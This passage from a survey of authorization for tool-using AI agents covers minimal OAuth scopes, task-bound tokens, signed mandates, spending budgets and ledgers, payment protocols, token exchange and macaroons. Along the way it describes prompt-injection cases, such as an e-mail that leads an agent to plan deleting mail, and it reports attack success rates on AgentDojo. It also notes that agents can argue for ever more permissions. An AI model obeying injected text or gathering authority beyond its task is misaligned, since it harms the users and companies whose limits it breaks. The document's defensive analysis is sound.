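Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, start from the OAuth scopes that services already publish. The agent first submits a plan, which lists the calls it intends to make. MiniScope then looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers them all. For each scope s, let x(s) be 1 if MiniScope selects it and 0 if not, and let cost(s) be the number of methods, or kinds of call, that the scope allows. The problem is to

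minimize Σ cost(s)·x(s),

where every planned call must have at least one selected scope that allows it. Taking the narrowest scope for each call separately and adding them up may give a larger set than necessary, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of 37 methods are available by more than one route through the hierarchy of scopes.

MiniScope asks the user to approve any permission scope the agent doesn't yet have. The user can allow it once, for the session, or always, or refuse. The agent receives only a session token, never the user's real credentials, and MiniScope checks each call before forwarding it. If an e-mail contains an instruction to delete messages, and the agent adds that to its plan, the user will see a request for full access to the mailbox during a job that only involved replying.

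In tests with requests that a language model had written for ten real applications, MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. When language models were asked to choose the scopes, commercial models from 2025 found the smallest set in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%. Six connectors in ChatGPT and Claude requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised as read-only, but it had scopes for 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were.

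MiniScope assumes that tools work as described and that users judge requests sensibly. It doesn't restrict arguments, so an agent with a scope for sending email can email anyone. It also keeps all existing scopes when a later task needs more, which is convenient for the user but lets old permissions accumulate.

Sometimes there is no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) examines the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. An agent that needs to read a project's metadata in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, can use either a scope that covers 286 methods in 10 services and includes writing, or a read-only scope that covers 565 methods in 27 services. Each allows something that the other doesn't. MiniScope's measure would favour the first because it covers fewer methods, but a company that mainly fears damage to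 its data would choose the read-only scope.

Xu found such ties in 29.8–33.3% of tasks for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, and in 3.2% of tasks for Google. He generated the tasks from the tables, so ties may be more or less common in actual use. When six leading models had to choose among sufficient grants, in 22.1% of decisions they picked one that another option matched or beat on all four of Xu's risk measures. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

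MiniScope also takes the plan as given, whereas Zhou and Zhang would have the agent first look for a good enough plan within its current grant. Suppose the purchasing agent could either compare the prices of suppliers A and B or ask ten other firms for quotes. If the agent submits the second plan, MiniScope will find the smallest scopes needed to contact all ten firms, even if the first plan would have been good enough.

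How much authority the agent needs then depends on who decides what result is good enough. If the goal is the lowest price on the market, only the second plan qualifies, and the agent has a good reason to ask for more authority. The sample grant therefore sets the goal as a fair price, which need not be the lowest. Without such a standard, an agent can nearly always argue that a slightly better result needs a few more permissions.

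### Tying permissions to one task

PAuth, the system in *Beyond OAuth*, doesn't use scopes. Sharma and colleagues argue that finer scopes can't solve the problem, because the right parameter for an operation often depends on a value nobody knows in advance. For example, no fixed scope can express "pay a quarter of my Citi balance from my Chase account".

With PAuth, the user signs that sentence, and both banks receive it. A language model at each bank translates it into a short program in a restricted language, and ordinary code then works out what that bank should expect. Chase should expect one transfer to Citi, for a quarter of the Citi balance. When the agent asks Citi for the balance, Citi returns $400 in a signed "envelope" that also records where the figure came from. The agent passes this to Chase, which verifies the signature, does the division and accepts a payment of $100. If the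 agent tries to pay $101, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user. The agent has no remaining permission once the task is done.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them adapted from AgentDojo, and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks, for instance by changing an amount or a recipient. When the task descriptions were complete, PAuth let all 100 tasks run without prompting the user and blocked all 634 wrong calls. With the original wording, it prompted the user on 29 of the 100 tasks because their descriptions left out a detail or referred to a file. Translating a task cost between $0.002 and $0.038 for each server involved.

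These results are very good, but the researchers had rewritten the tasks to be unambiguous. For example, one request was to update the rent payment, and the revised version gives the new amount. PAuth also relies on the servers' models to translate the task correctly, on each server to report its own data truthfully, and on users to read every task carefully before signing. The servers see the full text of the task, which some users won't like. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani and colleagues (2026) object that a task can be ambiguous to translate and that a manipulated prompt may include more than the user intended.

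PAuth seems better suited to one-off tasks than to ongoing ones. It could probably enforce "Order 40 of these seals from the cheaper of A and B if they cost less than $300", but "Keep the workshop stocked" doesn't specify any parts or prices.

### Signing the grant

The Mandato system takes its name from the Italian contract of mandate, by which one person acts for another. Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, defines a mandate as

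M = (id, P, A, Σ, Γ, V, D, σ),

with an identifier, the principal P, the agent A, a list Σ of what the agent may do, conditions Γ (including a stated purpose), a period of validity V, rules D for sub-delegation, and the principal's digital signature σ over everything else. This covers most of the sample grant, although there is no separate field for an accountable owner.

Each entry in Σ names a tool, limits on its arguments, an optional quota, and one of three classes: "auto", "confirm" or "forbid". The purchasing agent could have an "auto" entry for orders of up to $1,000 and a "confirm" entry for orders of up to $2,000. An order of $600 matches both and goes through. An order of $1,500 matches only the second and waits for confirmation from a person, who sees the relevant clause next to the order. An order of $2,500 matches neither, so Mandato blocks it. Under Racioppi's decision rule,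 a call that matches both an "auto" and a "forbid" entry also goes through, whereas in Progent the "forbid" rule would take precedence. Anyone writing a mandate would have to check for such overlaps.

Mandato runs as a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers, which accept connections only from the proxy, so the agent can't bypass it. A sub-agent's mandate may only narrow its parent's. The principal can revoke a mandate with a signed notice, and the proxy refuses calls if its list of revocations is too old.

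The proxy logs every decision, including refusals. Each entry holds the time, the call, the mandates and versions that applied, the outcome and the result of each check. It also holds a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry and the previous hash:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ∥ r_i),

where r_i is the rest of entry i and ∥ means "followed by". Anyone who alters an old entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. An outside service regularly timestamps the latest state, so the operator can't quietly recompute the whole chain. The operator could still leave out entries made since the last timestamp, as Racioppi acknowledges. If the principal later ratifies an action that Mandato refused or held back, a new entry records this and the old one stays.

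Racioppi has not yet measured any of this. The system is still being built, and the paper sets targets, such as a log entry for every call even when the proxy restarts. Racioppi also says that scholars and courts have yet to test the claim that a signed mandate is a legal act of delegation.

### How a limit gets lost

A well-written grant can lose its limits before it reaches the service that carries out the action. In Zhou and Zhang's e-mail case, the policy allows the agent to send one summary to Alice, but the credential allows it to send any e-mail. Restricting the credential to e-mails to Alice would still let the agent send her the payroll, so the checks have to cover both content and recipient.

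Comparing what the checks let through with what the policy allows requires translating the service's terms into the policy's, which is easy to get wrong. For example, a policy might allow email only to Alice, but the mail service identifies recipients only by address. If Alice's address forwards to a list of twelve people, a program that compares addresses will pass a message that the policy forbids. For a program to make the comparison, Zhou and Zhang therefore require the translation to include every effect a call might have. They also require the policy to use a simple enough logic and the agent to have no unchecked route to the service.

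The missing limits can go in the credential, the service's own checks, or a program that inspects requests before they reach the service. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) compares two kinds of token. The first has a valid signature, an expiry date and the name of the task, but no limit on actions or resources. Naming the task makes this token look narrow but doesn't restrict anything. The second adds limits on actions and resources, and the service checks each request against them.

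A low rate of successful attacks doesn't prove that the condition holds, because the attacks may not have tried the authority that was left open. *Ajar* (2026) measures that authority by testing calls that a task doesn't need and counting how many a defense allows, weighted by the harm they could do. It also counts how many necessary calls the defense allows. Two of the five defenses it tested on AgentDojo allowed nearly the same harm-weighted share of unneeded calls, with a difference of less than 0.009, but the share of harmless tasks that agents completed differed by 37 percentage points. Progent's 1.0% likewise applies only to AgentDojo's attacks and doesn't measure how many unneeded calls its policies would allow.

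### Whether anyone can set the limits in advance

Researchers disagree about whether a person or program can settle an agent's permissions before it starts work. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, a system for coding agents that predicts the necessary permissions before the agent reads anything from the code repository or a tool. CapScope uses this prediction to set a limit for the whole task that the agent can't raise. Sub-agents may receive only some of these permissions. Hostile text in the repository can't influence the limit, because the agent reads it only after CapScope has set the limit.

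Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, argue that no fixed set of permissions can give a general-purpose agent least privilege, because a set broad enough for everything the work might require will be too broad for most of it. They propose a small baseline from which the agent can borrow further permissions for a limited time, within limits set by the owner. Borrowing draws on a budget, with larger deductions for more powerful permissions and repeated requests, and an agent that uses up its budget returns to the baseline. They leave open whether these deductions would reduce excess authority without blocking legitimate work.

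Progent's tests offer some evidence for both fixed and changeable policies. On AgentDojo, a fixed policy that a model drafted from the user's request cut successful attacks from 39.9% to 2.5%. Many of the requests stated their goal clearly, so a fixed policy could work well. Allowing the policy to change reduced successful attacks further, to 1.0%, and let agents complete more tasks. In some jobs, like Alice's to-do list, the request doesn't mention the work at all.

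CapScope's ceiling and the owner's envelope are both outer limits that the agent cannot raise, so the remaining disagreement is about whether the agent's authority should change within that limit. An owner can often set such a limit without knowing the steps the agent will take. The pump company can't predict how its agent will replace a discontinued seal, but it knows that the agent should not sign a contract or send out the company's drawings.

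Zhou and Zhang propose staged authorization, because finding a plan may take less access than carrying it out. The pump company could first let the agent spend an hour reading its catalogue, the two suppliers' price lists and public web pages, with no permission to send e-mail or place orders. If supplier A sells an equivalent seal, the agent can order it under the existing grant. If only an unlisted firm has one, the agent proposes that firm to the finance director and explains why suppliers A and B won't do.

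Staging is probably the best available approach to unfamiliar work, but exploration carries risks. A web search can reveal what the company is building, and a hostile page can influence the plan the agent later presents for approval. The finance director should therefore see the alternatives the agent rejected. Staging also creates more requests for someone to read. Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval while its conditions still hold and combining related calls into one request, though a combined request gives the person more to judge.

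## Spending limits and other budgets

The pump company's January grant lets the purchasing agent spend up to $500 an order but doesn't limit the number of orders. At 40 orders a month, the agent can spend $20,000 a month without failing a check. Version 6 of the grant also lacks this limit. Forty orders of $1,000 come to $40,000, and none is large enough to need the purchasing manager's approval.

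### Kinds of limit

| Limit | Example | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Per transaction | $500 an order | Any number of orders |
| Per period | $6,000 a month | The whole $6,000 in one day, at one supplier |
| Per counterparty | $4,000 a month at each supplier | Another $4,000 for every supplier that joins the list |
| Shared by several agents | $10,000 a month for all the company's agents together | One agent spending the money before the others need it |

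Each limit leaves some spending uncontrolled, so a company will usually want more than one. For example, a limit per supplier would have done little on its own after September, because an agent that can add suppliers can raise the total it is allowed to spend.

A spending limit also needs a clearly defined period. A limit of $6,000 per calendar month allows an agent to spend $12,000 in two days, with $6,000 on January 31 and another $6,000 on February 1. Applying the limit to any 30 consecutive days prevents this, but the system then has to keep the date of every order as well as a running total.

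Dakota, a company that sells payment software to businesses, combines several of these limits. It caps what an agent may pay each payee in a given period and what the agent may pay in total, and every payment must satisfy both caps. It also counts scheduled payments against the budget before they are made. Otherwise, a customer could schedule more than the budget allows and find out only when a payment fails days later.

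Raising a spending limit can accidentally reset the amount counted as spent. Dakota's customers once had to cancel a mandate and create a new one to change its limit, and the new mandate started with nothing spent. Now the spending carries over. If an agent has spent 9,000 of a monthly 10,000 and the customer raises the limit to 20,000, the agent has 11,000 left to spend. The pump company should also carry spending over whenever it issues a new version of its grant.

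### Why checking each payment alone cannot enforce a total

To enforce a limit of L per order, a program needs to know only the amount of the order, a, and check that a ≤ L. To enforce a total of B, it also needs S, the sum the agent has already spent, and checks that

S + a ≤ B.

Neither the order nor the agent's credential contains S, the amount the agent has already spent. Someone has to keep that total, and everyone who can approve a payment has to use it. If suppliers A and B each counted only their own sales, an agent with a $6,000 limit could spend $6,000 at each.

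*SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a review of blockchain payments between agents, lists "misuse under valid authorization" among the main open problems. A simple case is forty valid orders that add up to more than the company wanted to spend. The review classifies cumulative limits separately from per-transaction limits because a cumulative limit depends on earlier transactions. A cumulative limit also catches purchases that someone has split to stay under a per-transaction limit.

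Agents can together exceed a user's limit even when each stays within its own. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorizes an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates the job to two purchasing agents and permits each to buy one item. Both do, and the user ends up with two items.

The agent could instead divide the budget between its sub-agents. That works for money, though it wastes some. If two sub-agents have $300 left each, neither can buy a $500 motor. Dividing doesn't work for a single item, which has to go to one sub-agent or the other.

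### Reserving money before spending it

Suppose two of the pump company's agents share a monthly budget of $6,000 and have spent $4,500 of it. Each looks up the balance and sees $1,500. One then orders a motor for $900 and the other orders seals for $800, which puts them $200 over budget. Dakota warns its customers that the remaining budget its software reports is not a reservation, and that another payment may use up the money first.

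Zhou and Zhang's remedy is to check the remaining budget and reserve part of it in one indivisible step. Let R be the money reserved for orders in progress. The ledger accepts an order only if

S + R + a ≤ B,

and it adds a to R before it considers any other request. When the supplier confirms the order, the ledger moves the amount from R to S. If the order fails, the ledger releases the money.

| Time | Event | Spent | Reserved | Available |
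|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Both agents start work | $4,500 | $0 | $1,500 |
| 10:01 | The first agent reserves $900 for a motor | $4,500 | $900 | $600 |
| 10:01 | The other agent asks for $800 for seals, and the ledger refuses | $4,500 | $900 | $600 |
| 10:02 | The motor order times out | $4,500 | $900 | $600 |
| 10:05 | The agent's software sends the same order again and gets no answer | $4,500 | $900 | $600 |
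| 10:30 | The supplier confirms one order | $5,400 | $0 | $600 |

At 10:02 nobody at the pump company knows whether the supplier missed the order or accepted it and failed to reply. The software can safely resend the order only if it uses the same identifier both times and the supplier checks for duplicates. The supplier will then recognise the repeated order and won't ship a second motor.

A supplier that ignores duplicate orders may still not report whether the original went through. The software then has to query the supplier or wait for a record such as an invoice. Until then, the ledger should hold the $900, because the company may already owe it. If the supplier never responds, the money stays on hold until somebody calls.

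Each reservation should also record the version of the grant that authorized it, so that the ledger can refuse a retry if the company has since revoked that grant. (Revoking the grant does not stop an order that has already reached the supplier.)

These techniques are standard in distributed computing, where a program that retries sends the same request again. After the timeout, an agent might instead conclude that supplier A is down and order the motor from supplier B, order the parts separately, or use a different tool. The new order has a new identifier, and supplier B has never seen the old one, so neither supplier can detect the duplicate and two motors arrive.

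A dollar budget limits the damage because the second motor needs its own reservation. In the example, the ledger would refuse it because only $600 is left, but early in the month there would be enough money for two motors. To prevent the duplicate even then, the company has to budget the item itself. If the ledger holds a reservation for "one motor for the test bench", it can refuse a second motor from any supplier until the outcome of the first order is confirmed. That requires software that can recognize when two differently worded orders meet the same need, which is harder than comparing identifiers. Sometimes a person will have to decide.

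Duplicates matter more for disclosures than for purchases, because the company can probably return a surplus motor but can't take back a drawing that the agent has sent to two firms.

A shared ledger is also a single point of failure. If it goes down, the company must either stop its agents or let them spend unchecked. Dakota refuses payments when it lacks a reliable figure for the remaining budget. This seems right for purchases of seals and motors, where an hour's delay does little harm.

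### Budgets for actions

Money is the easiest thing to budget because every order already has a price. A company can also count and limit the e-mails an agent sends and the files it deletes, since too many of either can do harm. The pump company might allow its agent 20 e-mails a day and two proposals for new suppliers a week. The limit on proposals would also help the finance director, who is unlikely to read thirty proposals carefully.

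Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a "delegation budget" with six ceilings for each session of work:

- the number of times agents may pass the work on
- the cumulative "blast radius", a score for how much damage the agents' actions could do
- irreversible effects
- the sensitivity of the data
- combinations of actions across different domains
- the cost of computing

Software outside the model sets the ceilings when the session starts and tracks usage against them, so the agent can't negotiate them. Some ceilings are ordinary budgets that the agent uses up as it works. Others, such as the ceiling on data sensitivity, look more like per-transaction limits.

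The blast radius of a resource is a weighted sum of three scores between 0 and 1:

blast = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity.

These are Muruaga's default weights, and an organisation can choose its own. In his examples, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40, an external e-mail 0.78 and a production database 0.88. The e-mail scores nearly as high as the database mainly because nobody can recall it once it is sent.

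When an agent delegates work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's ceilings may be lower than the agent's but never higher. The sub-agent also inherits everything the chain has already used. Suppose a session starts with a blast-radius ceiling of 2, and the first agent sends an external e-mail, which uses 0.78 and leaves 1.22. The agent then starts a sub-agent, whose ceiling by default is 70% of the agent's, or 1.4. Subtracting the inherited 0.78 leaves the sub-agent 0.62, which is enough to edit a shared document but not to send an external e-mail.

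Muruaga proves a general version of this. Let R(p) be the resources that agent p may use, β(p) its ceiling and c(p) the amount already consumed. The resources it can still reach are

BR(p) = R(p) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ β(p) − c(p)}.

A sub-agent's permitted resources are a subset of its parent's. Its ceiling is no higher than its parent's, and its inherited consumption is no lower. BR for the sub-agent is therefore a subset of BR for the parent, so an attacker who takes over an agent far down the chain gets no more reach than the agents above it had.

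The proof compares each agent only with the one above it, so it doesn't cover two sub-agents of the same parent. Each could start with the parent's remaining budget and both could spend it, as in Zhou and Zhang's case of the two items. To prevent that, the software would have to charge both sub-agents' spending to one account and admit their actions one at a time.

Muruaga tested the system on 99 delegation scenarios, with chains of two to eight steps. It correctly allowed 23 and blocked the other 76. In a separate set of attacks, it stopped an agent from making three transfers on a budget of two. These tests suggest that the code works as designed, but Muruaga wrote them himself.

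The results on public benchmarks are more impressive but provide little evidence about budgets. Muruaga assumed that an attacker fully controlled the model and inserted the attacker's tool call directly into AgentDojo's tasks. Attacks that send data or money out succeeded in 75–100% of cases without the system and in none with it. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation, such as adding false calendar entries.

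Most of this came from two other parts of the system. One checks actions against the purpose declared at the start, and the other forbids combinations of actions, such as reading confidential data and then sending a message outside. Whether an action completes a forbidden combination depends, like a spending total, on what the agent has already done. The protection also depends on having a complete list of forbidden combinations. On another benchmark, removing one pair from the list raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%.

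The protection lowered agents' task completion rate by 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated a person who approved requests, and by 13.9 points when nobody approved them.

All the counts reset each session, so an agent can read a confidential file in one session and send it out in the next. A monthly budget needs a record that outlasts the session.

### How payment schemes record a user's mandate

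Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body developing it as a standard. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways to authorize a purchase. A user who is present sees the finished shopping cart and signs for it. A user who will be away signs an "open" mandate, which sets conditions such as a maximum price and names the key that the agent must use. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it uses that key to sign a "closed" mandate for it and sends both mandates.

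Each purchase needs two of these mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the company that supplies the payment credential and to others who process the payment. Ordinary code has to verify both mandates, because AP2 treats every language model as a potential attacker.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the limits that a payment mandate can contain, including a range for each payment, a list of allowed payees, a frequency, a maximum number of payments and a total budget. The pump company could allow at most 40 payments of up to $500 each to suppliers A and B. Without a total budget, the agent could still spend up to $20,000.

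The budget covers the whole life of the mandate, so to allow $6,000 a month the company would have to sign a new mandate every month or define a new kind of limit. The mandate also has no separate total for each payee, although the company could sign one mandate per supplier. The company would also have to be careful with units, because the documentation defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents but gives "100.50" in one of its examples. A program that treated dollars as cents would be wrong by a factor of 100.

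AP2 says that a limit on repeated payments requires someone to track earlier ones, but it doesn't explain how several companies should share a running total. If a mandate allows a card from one provider and a bank account from another, each provider might count only its own payments.

AP2's rule against double spending resembles holding a reservation. An agent that has presented a mandate may not present another until it receives a signed receipt rejecting the first, so it can't retry just because a request timed out. The rule binds only the agent's own software, and payment companies may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to. The current version doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so it offers no solution for sub-agents that share a budget.

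Mastercard's Agent Pay gives agents card credentials with limits on their use. Zhang and colleagues note that the network processes each payment as an independent authorization. In March 2026 Mastercard published the specification of Verifiable Intent, a cryptographic record of what a user authorized. According to Fintech News Singapore, Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to work with AP2 and planned to build it into Agent Pay. Verifiable Intent supports limits on merchants, goods, payees and amounts, as well as budgets and recurring payments.

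A signed budget doesn't show how much of the money is left. EMVCo (2026), which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, makes this point in announcing a draft framework for card payments by agents. Cumulative budgets and recurring purchases may need a shared record for several companies to consult. The draft proposes "Intent Services", where companies could register a user's instructions and look up their current state before, during and after a payment. EMVCo took comments on the draft until 30 September. The framework is a basis for possible specifications and is not yet a working service.

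The UK's variable recurring payments are an older and simpler arrangement. A customer lets a payment company take money from a bank account, up to a maximum per payment and per period, such as a month. The customer's bank checks every payment against both limits. The bank can track the total by itself because all the money leaves one account, so the arrangement wouldn't work for an agent that pays from several accounts.

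| Scheme | Cumulative limit | Evidence for a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | A total and a number of payments for each mandate | Signed mandates for the goods and the payment, with a signed receipt for each |
| Verifiable Intent | Budgets and recurring payments | A cryptographic record of the user's instructions, from which only the necessary details are disclosed |
| EMVCo's draft | A shared record of the budget's current state (proposed) | Registered instructions that companies can retrieve after a payment (proposed) |
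| UK variable recurring payments | A maximum for each period | The bank's record of the customer's consent and of the payments |

AP2 leaves the most detailed evidence of what an agent bought. The merchant or the agent can supply the checkout documents, and the agent or the payment companies can supply the payment documents. A hash links the two sets, so nobody can pair a payment with a different shopping cart. The bank's record of a variable recurring payment shows the amount and the recipient, but not what the agent bought.

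Suppose the purchasing agent spends $7,000 on a $6,000 budget. The documents for each order would show a purchase from an allowed supplier within the price limit. To prove the overspending, the pump company would need the payment receipts for all the orders, but AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep them or how to retrieve them.

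## Proving who acted and on whose behalf

In December the purchasing manager could at least see that the agent had placed the order for the trial batch, because the agent had its own account. Many agents instead log in as an employee or through a service account that several programs share, and the records then show much less about who acted.

### Three ways to log in

Suppose the manager asks the purchasing agent to replace the motor on the test bench, and the agent orders one from supplier A for $900. The entry in supplier A's log depends on how the agent logged in:

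| Login | Log entry | What a reader can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's own | 10:04, purchasing manager, ordered one motor, $900 | Whether she or a program placed the order |
| A shared service account | 10:04, procurement-service, ordered one motor, $900 | Which program placed it, and for whom |
| The agent's own identity, acting for the manager | 10:04, purchasing agent for purchasing manager, ordered one motor, $900 | Whether she wanted this motor |

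Letting an agent use a person's password requires no setup, and *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it as a common pattern. It weakens non-repudiation, which Bucci and Lu's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* defines as the property of a record that prevents the responsible party from credibly denying an action. If the manager shared her password, she could blame the agent for an order she placed herself, and the agent's mistakes would appear under her name. The agent would also gain her authority to order up to $10,000 from listed suppliers, although version 6 of the grant limits it to $2,000.

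An agent can act under a person's identity without being given their password. Developers often run agents on their own computers under their own accounts, so every command appears to come from the developer. An agent that clicks through a website can also look like the user. South (2025) warns in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* that such agents bypass the authorization controls built into programming interfaces. The paper was written for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard.

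A shared service account hides both the principal and the agent. If the pump company's nightly stock program and its purchasing agent both log in as "procurement-service", supplier A can't tell them apart, and the company has to search each program's records for an order at 10:04. Such accounts often rely on an API key, a fixed string that works for anyone who has a copy.

To give the agent its own identity, the company needs a name for it and a way to prove that name. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this with existing standards. Each agent gets exactly one identifier and a short-lived credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. When the agent sends a request, the software around the language model signs it with the key, so someone who steals only the credential can't impersonate the agent. The model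 must never see the credentials, because hostile text might cause it to reveal them. Because signing happens outside the model, the signature doesn't show whether a misleading e-mail led the model to make the request.

It is less clear what the identifier should name. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) distinguishes between the software, one running instance of it, its operator and its principal. If twenty copies of the purchasing agent share an identifier, the log can't show which one read the stranger's e-mail.

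### Exchanging one token for another

RFC 8693, an extension to OAuth from 2020, lets a program exchange one token for another and gives the new token separate fields for the person and the program. For the motor, it could work like this:

1. The manager logs in at the company's authorization server and approves the job. The server issues a token that names her as the subject.
2. The agent sends this "subject token" back to the server with an "actor token" that proves its own identity. It also states which service it wants to use and what it wants to do there.
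3. The server verifies both tokens and checks the company's policy. The subject token may itself name who is allowed to act for the manager.
4. The server issues a new token with the manager in the field "sub" and the agent in the field "act".
5. The service that receives the new token checks the signature, the expiry date, whether the token is meant for that service, and whether it covers the request.

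The actor token is optional. If the agent leaves it out, the server may issue a token that names only the manager, which RFC 8693 calls impersonation. The log entry then looks the same as if the agent had logged in with her password. A company that uses token exchange may therefore be unable to tell from its logs whether an agent or an employee acted.

Before ordering, the agent starts a sub-agent to compare the two suppliers' prices. It asks the server for another token, this time with its own token as the subject token and the sub-agent's as the actor token. The result has one "act" field inside another:

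| Token | "sub" | "act" | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the purchasing agent | Purchasing manager | Purchasing agent | Read prices and place an order |
| For the sub-agent | Purchasing manager | Sub-agent, and inside that the purchasing agent | Read prices |

The outermost actor is the current one, which is making the request, and the actors nested inside it are those that came before. Under RFC 8693, a service must base its decision only on the subject and the current actor, and earlier actors are included for information. If the purchasing agent turned out to be compromised, a price server that followed the standard could not refuse the sub-agent just because the purchasing agent was listed as an earlier actor, although an investigator could use that entry later.

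The standard doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one either. That depends on the server's policy, so a badly configured server could give the sub-agent permission to place orders.

Kasselman and colleagues also put the user in "sub", but name the agent in another field, "client_id". This is enough for one agent, but "client_id" can hold only one program, so a company that wants the whole chain needs to record the earlier agents somewhere else.

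It can be difficult to decide whom to name in "sub". Suppose a mechanic, rather than the manager, asks the agent to order the motor. If "sub" names the mechanic, a service that checks the subject's own rights should refuse the request, because the company's delegation schedule gives the mechanic no authority to order anything. The order goes through if the manager is the subject, but the log then names someone who may not have known about it. An accurate record would name the mechanic as the person who asked and the manager as the source of the authority. South notes that no popular protocol supports an agent that works for several people with different permissions.

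### Passing a request between companies

Supplier A probably has its own authorization server, which would not normally accept a token from the pump company's server. The agent can exchange its token at the pump company's server for a signed statement addressed to the supplier's server, then exchange that statement there for a token the supplier accepts. The supplier still relies on the pump company's server to identify the agent, so if someone has broken into that server, every name in the chain may be false.

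Inside supplier A, the order may pass through programs for stock, billing and delivery. If they all forward the agent's token, a copy may end up in a log file, where a thief could find it and use it to order something else. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the supplier exchange the agent's token for a transaction token, which is tied to one transaction and its details, so a thief who found the one for the $900 motor couldn't use it to order $9,000 of parts.

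### A delegation that the user signs

In token exchange, the authorization server vouches for the manager's approval. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, would have her sign the delegation herself. They build on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that tells a service who the user is, and propose three tokens:

| Token | Who is behind it | What it contains |
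|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | The OpenID provider, where the user logs in, signs it | Who the user is |
| Agent-ID token | The agent's owner registers the agent and controls its keys | Which agent this is, and optionally its abilities and limits |
| Delegation token | The user signs it | References to the other two tokens, the agent's permissions, and when they end |

To buy the motor, the purchasing manager logs in at the provider, registers the agent there and signs a delegation token. Supplier A then checks that the provider issued her ID token, that the agent's token is genuine, and that the delegation token refers to both. The references can be hashes of those tokens, so nobody can attach her permission to a different agent. Supplier A also checks her signature, the expiry date and whether the order is within the limits.

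A dishonest administrator at the authorization server could issue an ordinary delegated token in the manager's name without her knowledge. To forge a delegation token, the administrator would need her key or would have to get supplier A to accept a false key as hers. The signed mandates that Racioppi proposes give the same protection. This protection requires the manager to keep a key safe and read what she signs.

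The agent's own token can also record what the agent can't do, so that a service can take it into account. South and colleagues imagine a text-only agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as it would a doctor and sends it a patient's full records, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent makes its diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks a standard note saying that the agent did not use all the information. If the agent had used a token that listed its limitation, the portal could have asked for a human review.

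Suppliers may also use agents, and the pump company would want to know that a quote really comes from supplier A. South and colleagues argue for mutual authentication, in which each agent proves whom it represents. Their example is a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent settling a claim. Without this proof, an impostor could pose as the hospital and submit false claims, or the insurer's agent could refuse valid claims because it could not confirm that they were genuine.

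### Restrictions that a holder cannot remove

Attenuation is the rule that an agent may narrow the authority it passes on but never widen it. For example, an agent might let a sub-agent read prices but not place orders. With token exchange, the agent has to request each narrower token from the authorization server. Macaroons, a kind of token that researchers at Google and elsewhere described in 2014, let the agent narrow its own token without asking anyone.

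Suppose supplier A issues a macaroon with an identifier n and keeps a secret key K. It uses HMAC, a function that computes a short fingerprint from a key and a text. Nobody can compute the fingerprint without the key or work out the key from the fingerprint. The supplier first computes

t₀ = HMAC(K, n).

Each restriction rᵢ then produces a new fingerprint, with the previous one as the key:

tᵢ = HMAC(tᵢ₋₁, rᵢ).

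The supplier adds the restriction r₁, "no order above $2,000", and gives the agent n, r₁ and the fingerprint t₁. Before passing the macaroon to its sub-agent, the agent adds r₂, "read prices only", and r₃, "before 10:30 today". The sub-agent receives n, the three restrictions and the last fingerprint, t₃.

To delete the 10:30 deadline, the sub-agent has to present t₂, which it never received and can't compute from t₃. If it deletes the deadline but keeps t₃, the fingerprint won't match.

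When the request arrives, supplier A starts with K and n, recomputes the fingerprints in order and compares the last one with t₃. It then tests the request against every restriction. If A(r) is the set of requests that satisfy restriction r, the macaroon allows only

A(r₁) ∩ A(r₂) ∩ A(r₃).

Adding another restriction can't enlarge this set. If the sub-agent added "orders up to $5,000 allowed", supplier A would still refuse its orders because of r₂.

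The agent keeps its own macaroon, with t₁, so only the sub-agent is restricted. If the agent passes on its own macaroon by mistake, the sub-agent can place orders. A thief who copies a macaroon can normally use it too, unless one of its restrictions requires proof of holding a particular key. Checking a macaroon requires K, so supplier A can't let another company verify its macaroons without also letting that company forge them.

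The basic macaroon doesn't record who added each restriction. Supplier A can see that someone narrowed the token but not that the purchasing agent gave it to a sub-agent. Two newer designs, ZCAP and UCAN, have each party sign what it passes on, so the token records who passed it to whom as well as the restrictions. Bucci and colleagues regard them as the leading candidates for delegation through several agents.

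They also argue against the simpler remedy of forbidding agents to delegate authority, because an agent that needs help would then share its whole credential. That would give the helper more authority and leave a worse record.

Attenuation applies to each token separately, so an agent with one token for reading the company's drawings and another for e-mailing a supplier can still e-mail the supplier those drawings. Bucci and colleagues propose evaluating all of an agent's active delegations together when it acts.

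### Recording every agent in the chain

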